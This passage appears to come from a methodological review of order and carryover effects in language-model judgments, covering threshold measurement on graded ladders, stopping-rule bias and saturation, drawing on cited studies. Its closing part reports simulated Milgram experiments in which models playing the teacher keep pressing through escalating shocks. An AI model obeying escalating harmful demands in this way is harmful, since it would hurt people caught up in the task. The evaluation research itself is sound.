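*AMEL*'s closest test to an ordered run is a smaller one in which the conversation history consisted of the models' own answers. GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B each judged all 21 items of a task in a single conversation, ten times per order. In the fixed order, the seven clearly good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the clearly bad ones.

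The share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 at the fifteenth item, the first clearly bad one, and stayed there. A model that judged each item in a fresh context would produce much the same curve, because it would also say yes to the good items and no to the bad ones. The paper's main text describes the rise as drift, in which a model's own answers create an increasingly biased context, but an appendix acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the items' order from that of their difficulty.

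Comparing each answer with the same item's answer in a fresh context removes this problem. The mean score was then −0.015, not significantly different from zero (d = −0.07, p = 0.31). The fixed order therefore provides no evidence of carryover, but it does not rule it out, because early and late items could have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. The direction gap also cannot be calculated without a run from clear no to clear yes.

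A second order interleaved items with an expected yes and items with an expected no. Here the answers did differ from those given in fresh contexts, with a mean score of −0.116 (d = −0.46) and no trend across positions. The paper interprets this score as a general shift toward no, but does not specify which answer it counts in this test. If it counts noes, as it does for evenly split histories, the score means a shift toward yes, close in size to the 10.1 points found for those histories. Either way, the interleaved order moved the answers further from their fresh-context values than the sorted order did.

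### Verdicts on shuffled proposals

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied verdicts that models produced themselves. Each of three models received 30 research proposals in a single prompt and gave its accept-or-reject verdicts one after another. Each model did this for 200 random orders of the proposals, and the orders were the same for all three.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). This could mean that accepting one proposal makes the model less likely to accept the next.

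#### How much of the difference comes from shuffling

Part of this difference would appear even if the model ignored its earlier verdicts, because each proposal occurs only once in a batch. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 proposals and rejects the other 10, whatever their order. After an acceptance, 19 of the 29 other proposals would be accepted, or 65.5%. After a rejection, 20 of the 29 would be, or 69.0%. The difference is 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points.

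A judge whose verdicts vary from batch to batch produces a smaller difference. If m is the average probability of acceptance and s² is the variance of that probability across the proposals, independent verdicts on a shuffled batch of 30 give

P(accept | previous reject) − P(accept | previous accept) = s² / (29 · m(1 − m))

The largest value s² can take is m(1 − m), which occurs when each proposal gets the same verdict every time. The right-hand side then equals 1/29. Shuffling can therefore account for at most 3.4 of Gemini's 6.4 points, and the lower end of the interval, 3.9, is slightly above that limit.

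#### What remains after item quality

Li and Ding separated the two explanations with a statistical model of the verdicts, which they built to correct the averages that evaluators usually report. It gives the log-odds of an acceptance as

θ + b₁Y₁ + b₂Y₂ + b₃Y₃ + γF + u

where θ is the quality of the proposal, Y₁ is 1 if the previous verdict was an acceptance and 0 otherwise, and Y₂ and Y₃ do the same for the verdicts two and three places back. F is 1 only for the first proposal in a batch, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. With quality in the equation, b₁ no longer includes the effect of shuffling.

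The coefficient b₁ was negative for all three judges, including −0.529 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −1.055 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a proposal had a 50% chance of acceptance after a rejection, its chance after an acceptance would be 37% with Gemini and 26% with Claude. The effect on the average proposal is much smaller, because most proposals are further from the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

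The judges also differed in how far back the effect reached. For Gemini, only the latest verdict mattered. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best-fitting model included the previous three verdicts. Claude's coefficients for the second and third verdicts back were −0.380 and −0.311. Under Claude's fitted model, three acceptances in a row would lower a 50% chance of another acceptance to about 15%.

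These coefficients would produce anticipation on the water ladder. With the logistic curve from the first section (α = 5.5, β = 0.5), Gemini's coefficient would put the ascending threshold 0.26 levels below the descending one. Claude's three coefficients add up to −1.746, which would put it 0.87 levels below. These figures only illustrate scale, since the proposals came in random order and did not form a ladder.

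The first verdict in a batch differed from later ones. For six equally good proposals, the model fitted to Claude predicts an acceptance rate of 91% for the first, 42% for the second and 51% to 54% for the rest. The second rate is low partly because the second proposal nearly always follows an acceptance. For Gemini, the rate is 66% for the first proposal and about 69% for the rest.

The fitted models also predicted new data well. Li and Ding collected 100 more batches and checked how often each pair of verdicts occurred one, two and three places apart. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell inside the models' narrow 95% prediction intervals. This supports the equation as a description of the sequences, but does not identify the cause. The equation includes the previous verdict but not the previous proposal's quality, and good proposals are accepted more often. A negative b₁ could therefore mean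 that saying "accept" makes another "accept" less likely, or that a proposal looks worse after a good one.

### Good cases that make later ones look worse

In an older experiment, reported in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the earlier cases to test for *threshold priming*, an effect known from people who rate search results. Human assessors rate documents more generously after a series of poor ones.

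Four models rated the relevance of passages to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. Human assessors had rated all the test passages 2. In each prompt, the test passages followed other passages that were either all rated 3 or all rated 0 by humans, and the model scored the whole batch in one response. The experiment used ten queries, with 20 trials for each. The table gives the mean score of the test passages, averaged over the queries.

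| Model | After 4 highly relevant | After 4 irrelevant | After 8 highly relevant | After 8 irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

The first pair of columns is for four test passages and the second is for eight. Every model gave the same passages lower scores after highly relevant ones, except Llama 2 70B with the longer batches. The largest difference was 0.77 points for GPT-4o, about a quarter of the scale. The exception is small and only just significant (p = 0.049). Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be a form of anchoring, but did not test this.

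The effect also depended on the query. For "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-4o's mean score was 0.88 after four relevant passages and 1.74 after four irrelevant ones. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, the mean was slightly higher after relevant passages (1.37) than after irrelevant ones (1.21).

These models are now old, and the design can't show whether order caused the result. The test passages always came last, so the two conditions varied which other passages were in the prompt but not their position. A model that read the whole batch and then graded each passage relative to the rest would give the same result. The experiment also didn't score the test passages in fresh contexts, so it can't show whether the good passages lowered the scores, the poor ones raised them, or both.

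Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure with 49 queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models to test whether a simulated personality would weaken the effect. Telling the model to act as a person with high openness, for example, reduced the absolute difference between the two conditions in all eight settings for Llama 3 70B but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the study counted the settings in which the absolute difference shrank, its results do not show the size of the effect or whether it was contrast in each setting.

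### The same questions in reverse

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) reversed a series of questions that increases in severity. Nine models rated 70 social media comments using a ten-item hate speech questionnaire, with all the questions in one prompt. The questionnaire first asks whether the sentiment is negative and the comment disrespectful, and later asks whether the comment dehumanises a group, calls for violence against it and calls for its mass killing. A second version put the question about mass killing first and the one about sentiment near the end.

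The researchers estimated each model's severity, their term for its reluctance to choose a more hateful rating. Reversing the order of the questions increased this reluctance for most models, and significantly for four: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. For those four, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings were 1.31 to 1.84 times higher in the original order than in the reversed one.

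This resembles habituation. A model that starts with the most extreme question will usually answer that the comment does not call for mass killing, and may then keep giving mild ratings. If it starts with the mildest question, it will more often begin by calling the comment negative, and may keep giving harsh ratings. High ratings become less likely as the questions get more extreme and are more frequent in the ascending order, which matches the pattern for habituation in the first section's table.

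However, the prompts make this explanation doubtful. Both versions ended with the same response template, which listed sentiment first and mass killing eighth. A model that followed the template would write its answers in the original order even after reading the questions in reverse, so each answer would follow answers to the same questions in both conditions. The order in which it read the questions could still affect its answers, as could any reasoning it did before responding. Two smaller flaws were that the last two questions stayed in place and that the reversed version left out an example explaining dehumanisation.

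Sachdeva and Boudol also asked the models the questions one at a time. The models' ranking by severity remained similar, with a correlation of 0.854, but some models' estimates changed. MiniMax M2.5's severity fell by 0.63, meaning it gave hateful ratings more readily when asked each question alone.

### Whether the studies conflict

The table compares these experiments with Armstrong's coupling experiment and the experiment that added a prior score to a judge's prompt, both from the previous section. "Away" means that a favourable earlier case or answer made the next judgment less favourable.

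| Experiment | What came before | Source of the earlier answers | Layout | Movement of the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AMEL* | Other items, mostly good or mostly bad | Supplied, correct | Separate turns | Away, by the definition of the score |
| Li and Ding | Other proposals in random order | The model | One prompt | Away |
| Chen and colleagues, threshold priming | Other passages, all good or all bad | The model | One prompt | Away, with one exception |
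| Sachdeva and Boudol | Milder or more severe questions about the same comment | The model, if answers mattered at all | One prompt | Toward, in four of nine models |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | A low score for the same text | Supplied | One prompt | Toward, in seven of eight models |
| Armstrong's coupling experiment | Another question about the same thing | Supplied, yes or no | Separate turns | Mostly away in instruction-tuned models |

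The description in *AMEL* would contradict the two studies below it in the table if read literally, but it agrees with them when read using the paper's definition of its score.

Whether the earlier answers were supplied or the model's own does not explain the remaining differences, because movement away from the earlier answers appears in both cases. However, a model's own verdicts also reflect its state, so if it is lenient throughout one batch, acceptances will cluster there even if none of them causes another. Li and Ding found large differences in leniency between batches and needed a separate term to account for them. Supplying the answers avoids this problem, but the model may then have to continue from verdicts it would not have given.

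The subject of the earlier judgment seems to matter more. A previous score for the same text is evidence about that text. A verdict on a different proposal isn't evidence about the new one, but the model can compare the two proposals. This would explain assimilation in the prior-score experiment and contrast in the first three rows. It does not explain why *Old Habits Die Hard* found modest persistence across different questions on similar topics, although that persistence was in behaviours such as refusal, not in verdicts on the quality of a case.

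It is still unknown whether the contrast comes from the earlier cases or the earlier answers. In *AMEL*, bad items always came with mostly noes, and in the other two studies, the models' answers mostly followed the quality of the cases. Armstrong changed only the answer and found mostly negative effects, which suggests that the answers can contribute. But some of those effects may reflect the logic of the questions.

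*AMEL* tried to test whether histories of noes have a stronger effect because of the word "no" or because of the negative judgment it expresses. It replaced "Is this code production-ready?" with "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. If the word were responsible, histories of noes should still have the stronger effect under the new question. They did for GPT-4.1 Nano but not for Llama 3.2 3B. However, with 21 items per model, the difference between histories of noes and histories of yeses was not significant for either model under either question.

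The layout of the prompt limits how far the batch results apply to a conversation. In a batch, the model has all 30 proposals in its context before it gives its first verdict, so it can judge each one against all the others. In a run with separate turns, the model judges level 5 of the water ladder before level 6 is in its context. The difference in threshold priming can come from which items were in the set, but the serial effect in the shuffled proposals cannot, since all 30 were present every time.

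On the water ladder, contrast would produce anticipation and a negative direction gap. But the earlier cases in these studies were typically clear examples or a random mixture, so they often differed greatly from the next case. On a ladder, the most similar earlier case comes immediately before the next one. None of the experiments varied this similarity, so models' verdicts may shift away from very different earlier cases and toward similar ones.

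## Running ascending and descending series and measuring the gap

To measure the direction gap, an evaluator asks a model the same series of questions in ascending order in some conversations and in descending order in others. Three non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no study that had done this with a full series, so the procedure has to be adapted from work on human perception. Its rule for ending a run can create a gap even when earlier answers don't influence later ones.

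### Preparing the ladder

The levels should differ in only one quantity, as they do on the water ladder. If the case with 100 victims also mentioned a child, the model might say no at that level in both ascending and descending runs. This would not produce a direction gap, but the threshold could no longer be read as a number of victims. The risk is greater when someone rewrites the whole scenario at each level, from "minor" to "critical".

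The next step is to find roughly where the answer changes by presenting each level several times in fresh contexts. The ladder has to extend well past that point on both sides, and a ladder that suits one model may contain no change of answer for another. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), models had to reject flaws of graded size. On one family of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 36 flaws, down to a margin of 0.01%, so its threshold was below the bottom of the ladder. On the same tasks, the threshold was between 0.03% and 0.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and between 1% and 3% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

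The study bracketed each of these thresholds between two tested margins, using a rule that works on any ladder. The upper end of the bracket is the smallest margin at which the model rejected at least half of the flaws, provided it also did so at every larger margin. The lower end is the next smaller margin tested.

Once the evaluator has a bracket, they can add levels inside it. If the answer on the water ladder changes between 20 and 50 victims, adding cases with 25, 30 and 40 would reveal a gap too small to show on the original ladder. But the extra levels lengthen the runs and change the distance between levels. Two levels can span 10 to 50 victims on the original ladder and 20 to 30 on the finer one. The evaluator should therefore report thresholds in victims as well as in levels.

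#### Where to start each run

Students following an MIT OpenCourseWare manual for a hearing experiment vary both the starting level and the step size to discourage responses based on counting. A model in a new conversation has no earlier runs to learn from, but the starting level still matters because it determines how extreme the first case is and how many cases and answers are in the context when the series reaches the threshold.

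Human thresholds can depend on the starting level too. Verplanck and Cotton (1955), in *The dependence of frequencies of seeing on procedural variables*, had six students say whether they saw dim flashes of light. The long ascending series began four steps further from the threshold than the short ones. If the extra steps had made no difference, the change from no to yes would have come four flashes later. It came only 2.2 flashes later on average, so the students said yes to dimmer flashes in the long series. In descending series the change came 3.6 flashes later, which is not significantly different from four.

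An evaluator can choose starting levels so that the ascending and descending runs have the same number of earlier cases in context when they cross the threshold. With a threshold of 5.5, an ascending run from level 1 has five earlier cases when it reaches level 6, but a descending run from level 9 has only four when it reaches level 5. Starting the ascending run at level 2 gives both runs four. Starting at levels 3 and 8 gives them three each, and starting at levels 4 and 7 gives them two. If the gap is larger for the pairs of runs with more earlier cases, carryover is building up over the run.

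### Running the conversations

With the ladder ready, the runs themselves are simple.

1. Open a new conversation for every run, with the same instructions, question and sampling settings. Alternate between ascending and descending runs, so that any change the provider makes to the model affects both directions.
2. Present one level per turn and leave the model's own answer in the conversation.
3. Treat the model's reasoning the same way in every turn of every run.
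4. Continue to the end of the ladder, even after the answer has changed.
5. Record each verdict and, if the interface provides token probabilities, the log-odds of a yes.

Before the third step, the evaluator has to decide whether to keep the model's explanations in the context or cut every earlier turn down to its verdict. A model that argues at level 5 that 20 short illnesses are tolerable can reuse that argument at level 6. Keeping the explanations measures the carryover a user would encounter in an ordinary conversation, while cutting them isolates the effect of the cases and verdicts. Running the series both ways would show how much the explanations add. In the experiment on pairs of survey questions described earlier, Kang switched off the model's thinking mode so that each earlier answer was a single token. With a commercial model, the evaluator also has to check whether the provider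 passes hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

Some answers will be neither yes nor no. Repeating the question in the same conversation adds a turn that the other runs do not have, so it is safer to record the answer as unclear and go on to the next level.

#### Reading the log-odds

A verdict shows only which side of even odds the model came down on, while the log-odds also show how far it was from changing. Kang calculated the probability of a yes from the two answer tokens alone:

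P(yes | yes or no) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This is safe only if the model gives almost no probability to anything else. Kang required this probability to stay below 1% at every position, and the largest value was about 0.00002%. Kang also drew 200 pairs of answers in each order for selected questions, and their frequencies agreed with the calculated probabilities.

A later check of the software found that answers generated for many conversations at once did not match the calculated probabilities, although answers generated one at a time did. This problem could affect any evaluator who runs an open-weight model. Kang repeated the sampling checks one conversation at a time and reached the same verdicts. In a paired design, the ascending and descending runs should at least use the same batch size.

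Token probabilities are much less useful if the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually determines the answer, so the probability of a yes measured after it is close to 0 or 1, even if a second attempt would have ended differently. The evaluator then has to estimate the probability by running the whole turn, including the reasoning, many times.

### How stopping early creates a gap

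When each run ends at the first change of answer, the descending threshold tends to come out above the ascending one. Robert Herrick's *Psychophysical Methodology II* (1965) explains that this happens "on the basis of probability considerations alone" whenever the probability of a yes rises with the level.

In an example ladder, the probabilities of a yes at levels 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The answer is always no at level 0 and always yes at level 6. Each answer is independent of the others. An ascending run ends at level 3 if the answers at levels 1, 2 and 3 are no, no and yes, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315. The same calculation for every level gives the table below.

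| Level | Probability of yes | Ascending run ends here | Descending run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.221 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.009 | – |

An ascending run's threshold is half a level below the level where the run ends, and a descending run's is half a level above. Weighted by these probabilities, the mean threshold is 2.45 for ascending runs and 3.55 for descending runs. The direction gap is therefore −1.10 levels, even though each answer is independent of the others. An evaluator who treated this gap as evidence of an order effect would wrongly report anticipation.

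Suppose the answers at levels 1 to 5 are no, yes, no, yes, yes, whichever direction the series runs. The ascending run stops at the first yes it meets, at level 2, which gives a threshold of 1.5. The descending run stops at the first no it meets, at level 3, which gives a threshold of 3.5. If the answers are no, no, yes, yes, yes, both runs give 2.5. For the same set of answers, the ascending threshold can never be higher than the descending one, because every level below the first yes is a no. The gap comes entirely from sets of answers in which a yes lies below a no.

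If only one level is uncertain, a yes at one level can't occur with a no at a higher one, and the gap is zero. For example, if the probabilities of a yes at five levels are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, an ascending run is equally likely to stop at level 3 or level 4, and a descending run at level 3 or level 2. The mean threshold is 3.0 in both directions. If two neighbouring levels are uncertain, with probability p of a yes at the lower level and q at the higher, the gap is −2p(1 − q).

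The argument also applies when yes becomes less likely up the ladder, so the water ladder has the same problem. With the curve from the first section (α = 5.5, β = 0.5), runs that stop at the first change give mean thresholds of 5.32 and 5.68, a gap of −0.36. This is larger in magnitude than the −0.26 gap that Gemini's tendency to alternate verdicts on research proposals would produce. If the curve were half as steep (β = 1), stopping at the first change would produce a gap of about −1.5.

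#### The effect of smaller steps

The gap also depends on the distance between levels. *Relationships among Assumptions of the Method of Limits* (Herrick, 1968) showed that larger steps raise the ascending mean and lower the descending one if the psychometric function is symmetrical. In the example, using only levels 1, 3 and 5 shrinks the gap from −1.10 to −0.42, and adding a level halfway between each adjacent pair widens it to −1.84. Adding levels to measure the gap more precisely would therefore itself widen the gap.

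Urban (1908) had already reported this pattern in *The Application of Statistical Methods to the Problems of Psychophysics*. After a change to smaller steps, people noticed smaller differences in ascending series and missed larger ones in descending series. This would have happened even if each answer were independent of the others, but experimenters usually attributed it to expectation, because people knew which way the series was going.

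The stopping rule makes the direction gap unreliable but has little effect on a threshold averaged over both directions. According to *Psychophysical Methodology III* (1965), when the curve is symmetrical, the two means add up to the sum of the levels at which the probability of a yes reaches 0 and 1. In the example, 2.45 and 3.55 add up to 6, and their average is 3.0, the level at which yes and no are equally likely. *Psychophysical Methodology*, the 1969 journal version, concludes that the standard way of evaluating habituation and expectation is wrong, and includes supporting data.

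The bias can also hide an effect. A model with a true gap of +1 level on the water ladder would have a measured gap of only +0.64 in runs that stop at the first change, and a true gap of +0.36 would be measured as zero. A positive gap in such runs is therefore stronger evidence of habituation than it seems.

### Removing the gap that the stopping rule creates

#### Running every series to its end

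The simplest solution is to present the whole ladder in every run and count the yeses. On a ladder of n levels where yes becomes more likely at higher levels, a run's threshold is n + 0.5 minus the number of yeses. On the water ladder, it is 0.5 plus the number of yeses, so six yeses give 6.5. If the answers are independent, the expected number of yeses is the same in both directions, so the expected gap is zero. In the five-level example, both directions average 2.5 yeses, which gives a threshold of 3.0.

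Running each series to the end does not help if the evaluator still treats the first change of answer as the threshold. It is also unclear how to apply the usual midpoint rule when the answer changes several times. Tan and Pizlo's rule for detecting a stimulus, read literally, uses the highest no and the lowest yes in both directions, so it also avoids the bias.

Full runs take a few more turns but give more precise results. If the answers on the water ladder are independent, the threshold's standard deviation across runs is 0.71 levels when measured from a full count and 0.84 when measured from the first change. The standard error of the gap is about 0.22 levels with 20 full runs in each direction and about 0.10 with 100.

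A full run includes answers given after the first change, which complicates the count. If the language model answers no at level 5 by chance and tends to repeat itself, another no becomes more likely at level 6. The full count then includes carryover from both yeses and noes, which a statistical model with earlier answers as predictors can separate. Answers up to the first change are easier to interpret because all the answers before them in the run are the same.

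#### Comparison runs from fresh contexts

Some evaluators have only runs that stopped early, or want to stop early to save money. They can work out how large a gap the stopping rule would produce without carryover, and subtract that from the gap they measured.

1. Collect answers to every level in fresh contexts.
2. Build an artificial ascending run by drawing one of these answers at random for each level, from the same starting level as the real runs, and stopping at the first change.
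3. Build an artificial descending run in the same way.
4. Repeat both steps several thousand times and calculate the gap between the two mean thresholds.
5. Subtract this gap from the one in the real runs.

If real runs on the water ladder have a gap of −0.40 and the comparison runs have a gap of −0.36, the corrected gap is −0.04, and only that much can be attributed to carryover. If the real gap is +0.50 instead, the corrected gap is +0.86.

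The subtraction is a derivation from older results rather than an established procedure, but the calculation behind it is more than a century old. Urban worked with people who compared lifted weights. The probability that level k is the first to receive the answer "heavier" is

P_k = p_k · (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_{k−1})

where p_k is the probability of that answer at level k. The expected result is the sum of all the levels, each multiplied by its P_k. Urban pointed out that the product is the same whatever the order of its factors, so the answers do not have to come from an ordered series. This is why answers from separate conversations can stand in for a run. Fernberger's 1913 experiment, which Verplanck and Cotton describe, went a step further by computing thresholds for the method of limits from data collected with the method of constant stimuli, and comparing them with observed ones.

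The subtraction is a valid test for carryover, because the expected difference is zero when there is no carryover. It measures the size of carryover exactly only if earlier answers delay the change by the same number of levels, h, in both directions and leave the shape of the curve unchanged. The corrected gap is then 2h. If earlier answers also make the curve steeper or flatter, the stopping rule affects the real runs differently from the artificial ones, and some of that difference remains in the corrected gap. The estimates from fresh contexts also contain sampling error, which the evaluator has to add to that of the real runs.

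### When the answers hardly vary

The stopping rule causes problems when several levels are uncertain. Saturated answers cause a different problem, which Kang encountered when looking for order effects in pairs of survey questions. Ten of the 18 pairs came from historical surveys, three were versions of those with the names changed, and five were new pairs of yes-or-no questions. Kang called a pair saturated if the model gave one answer a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measured positions.

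By this rule, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated when the model answered directly. With the limit lowered to 0.95, all 18 were. For the eight pairs where it was possible, Kang then told the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll, and seven of the eight were saturated. The new instructions changed some answers completely but did not make them less certain.

Near-certain answers can still depend on irrelevant details. In the 13 pairs that labeled the options A and B, Kang ran every question twice, swapping the letters the second time. One of the study's measures of order effects adds up how much the probability of each answer changes when its question comes second instead of first, so it can range from 0 to 2. For one pair, the total was 1.56 with one assignment of letters and 0.05 with the other. An evaluator who used only one assignment would have found either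 a very large order effect or almost none. In eight of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed at least one of the study's two main order measures by more than 0.3.

To apply the same check to a ladder, the evaluator can define A as "acceptable" and B as "unacceptable" in half of the runs in each direction, and swap the definitions in the other half. The evaluator should calculate the gap for each version before averaging, because gaps of +2 and −2 would average to zero.

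#### What saturation does to a measured gap

When the probability of a yes is saturated, meaning close to 0 or 1, small carryover may not show up in the gap, while larger carryover can make the gap jump. Suppose that in fresh contexts the log-odds of a yes are +6 at level 5 of the water ladder and −6 at level 6, and that earlier yeses raise the log-odds by 2 and earlier noes lower them by 2. At level 6 of an ascending run, the log-odds are then −4, and the probability of a yes is only about 0.02. Even with 20 runs in each direction, there is roughly an even chance that no answer at either level will differ from its usual value, in which case the evaluator would measure a gap of zero although carryover had moved the log-odds by 2. If the shift were 7 instead, most ascending runs would continue to yes at level 6, and the gap would jump to more than a level.

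The usual measures of uncertainty also fail, because one hundred identical runs have a standard error of zero but show only how the model responds to one text. To find out whether the gap is general, the evaluator needs other ladders with the same structure, such as one about a dairy that delays a recall or an airline that delays an inspection. The results should include the gap for each ladder, not just the average.

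Fitted curves can be equally misleading. In the study of graded flaws, Fable 5.1's log-odds of rejecting a flaw on one task family rose by about 2 for every tenfold increase in the flaw's size. For GPT-6-Astra on another family, the estimate was 193. That model missed only one of 34 flaws, leaving a perfect split between rejected and missed sizes, so any sufficiently steep curve would have fitted the data. Opus 5.5 rejected everything in both families, so there was no variation to fit.

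#### How to screen for it

Kang recommends setting a rule for saturation before looking at the results. The rule for survey questions needs a small change on a ladder, because the answers at the extremes should be nearly certain. The evaluator instead checks whether any level near the threshold has a probability of yes between 0.01 and 0.99 in a fresh context. If none does, the evaluator can add levels inside the bracket. If the answer still flips from one level to the next with no uncertain level in between, the threshold is a bracket rather than a point, and only the log-odds can reveal small amounts of carryover.

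An evaluator without access to token probabilities needs many answers to establish saturation. Twenty identical answers are compatible with a probability of that answer as low as 0.86 at the 95% confidence level, and showing that the probability is above 0.99 would take 299. A small pilot can therefore rule out saturation if the model gives both answers at some level of the series, but it can't confirm saturation.

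### Gaps of either sign in people

Results from human observers conflict on the sign of the gap, so we can't use them to predict the sign for a model. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's hearing manual, ascending thresholds are generally higher than descending ones, which is the sign expected from habituation. Verplanck and Cotton found the opposite with flashes of light. Students had lower thresholds in sessions with only ascending series than in sessions with only descending series, and the difference was larger for long series.

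The stopping rule can't easily explain Verplanck and Cotton's result. Each series ended only after three identical answers in a row, and they fitted a curve to the share of yeses at each brightness instead of averaging the points of change. When they calculated thresholds in the classical way, the difference between ascending and descending thresholds grew, as one would expect from Herrick's later argument. They then recalculated the fitted thresholds as if each series had ended after two identical answers. Both thresholds rose by 0.02 log units, so the difference between them stayed the same.

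The gap disappeared when ascending and descending series alternated within a session. Those series were also shorter, since each began two steps beyond the point where the previous one had ended, so alternation may not have been the only reason. In *The Dependence of Frequencies of Seeing on Procedural Variables*, Cotton and Verplanck repeated the experiment with six more students and again found the lowest thresholds in ascending series. Stopping a descending series after one no instead of three made no significant difference.

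The scoring rule alone can reverse the sign of the gap. In 1934 Thorne reported higher ascending thresholds in 1,299 pairs of measurements. Verplanck and Cotton noticed that Thorne ended each ascending series when the observer had seen a light two times out of three, and each descending series when the observer had missed it two times out of three. The ascending threshold was therefore roughly the brightness people see 67% of the time, and the descending threshold the brightness they see 33% of the time, so the ascending threshold was bound to be higher with or without habituation.

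These experiments concern faint stimuli that people may fail to detect. Judging whether a harm is acceptable is more like deciding whether a colour still counts as green, because people can see the colour clearly but the word has no sharp boundary. In *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization*, Égré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013) showed people series of colours that changed gradually from one category to another, such as green to blue. They found enhanced contrast, in which people leave the first category too early, rather than the hysteresis they were looking for, in which people keep it too long. Enhanced contrast gives a negative gap, and it also occurred when people answered yes or no about a single colour name.

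Their explanation is that a borderline colour counts as both green and blue if people use the words loosely, and as neither if they use them strictly. Either answer is then defensible, so the order of the questions can determine which one people give. The same may be true of a repair delay that makes 30 people ill.

One possible cause of the gap in humans cannot operate in a model that starts each series in a new conversation. Cotton and Verplanck suggested that the end of a series strengthens the answers just before it, which would require the observer to carry something over to the next series. They also suggested that each response depends on the ones just before it in the same series. This could happen in a model too, because those responses are still in its context.

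## What a run in one direction can and cannot show

Many evaluations only escalate. The evaluator makes the case more severe or the request larger at each turn, then reports the level at which the model stops or changes its answer. This level depends on the model's threshold, but also on the earlier cases and answers, the length of the conversation and the rule that ends the run.

If these influences simply add up, the result of an ascending run is

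T = θ + p + c + s

where θ is the threshold in fresh contexts, p is the effect of position (having a certain number of earlier turns, whatever they contain), c is the carryover from the earlier cases and answers, and s is the effect of stopping at the first change. A single result can't determine four quantities, but a few added conditions can. The table uses invented results for the water ladder.

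| Condition | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each level in a fresh context | θ | 5.5 |
| Each level after as many neutral turns as come before it in the run | θ + p | 5.8 |
| Ascending runs that continue to the end | θ + p + c | 6.5 |
| Ascending runs that stop at the first no | θ + p + c + s | 6.3 |
| Descending runs that continue to the end | θ + p − c, if carryover delays the change equally in both directions | 5.1 |

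From the first result to the fourth, the successive changes are a position effect of 0.3 levels, a carryover effect of 0.7 and a stopping effect of −0.2. An evaluator who had run only the fourth condition would have reported 6.3 as the model's threshold.

The descending runs provide another estimate of the carryover c, because the gap of 1.4 levels between the ascending and descending thresholds is twice c. Position shifts both thresholds equally, so it cancels out of the gap but still affects their average of 5.8. Running both directions therefore does not replace the fresh contexts.

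### The simulated Milgram experiment

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake and rose in 30 steps to 450 volts. Of the 40 participants, 26 continued to the end. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had a language model write stories of such sessions one shock at a time, and 75 of 100 simulated participants continued to the end.

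Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, adapted this procedure for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. At each stage, the prompt gave the voltage and whether the learner had answered correctly, and the model wrote what "The Teacher" did next. The model then judged whether the teacher had stopped or hesitated. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter demanded obedience, and the run ended after more than five failed demands at one stage. Otherwise the story continued, with everything written so far still in the prompt.

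The average final level was 35.0 for GPT-4 and 29.1 for GPT-4o. The highest average was 36, although Milgram's ladder had only 30 shocks. The extra levels may be stages at which the learner answered correctly. The researchers discarded 15 of GPT-4o's runs, mostly because the model gave unusable answers as a judge. GPT-4o's average is biased if those runs would have ended earlier or later than the others.

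All the runs escalated, so they can't show whether GPT-4 wrote an obedient teacher because of the earlier shocks or would have done so even if the story had begun at 450 volts. A fresh story that begins at 450 volts would test this. For GPT-4o, a story with the same number of stages but only correct answers, followed by one severe shock, would separate the effect of length from that of the earlier shocks. A descending series would show whether giving the strongest shocks first makes the model more or less willing to give weaker ones.

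A run in one direction can show that a change to the prompt affects the final level. When the prompt described the teacher as extremely agreeable, GPT-4o's average final level fell to 16.2, and when it described the teacher as extremely disagreeable, the average rose to 36.0. Both groups went through the same series, so the description caused the difference. It is unclear whether the description changed the teacher's threshold or the influence of the earlier shocks.

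An ascending run can also reveal a sudden change at one level. In Aher and colleagues' simulation, disobedience peaked at 300 volts, where the victim starts pounding on the wall. Carryover that built up gradually would not produce a peak at that step. But the peak doesn't establish a voltage threshold, because the victim's behaviour changed along with the voltage.

### Replications with newer models

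Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 open-weight models with 12 shock buttons. The model itself played the teacher and had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". Each model had 30 runs in each of eight conditions, and all 2,640 runs were ascending.

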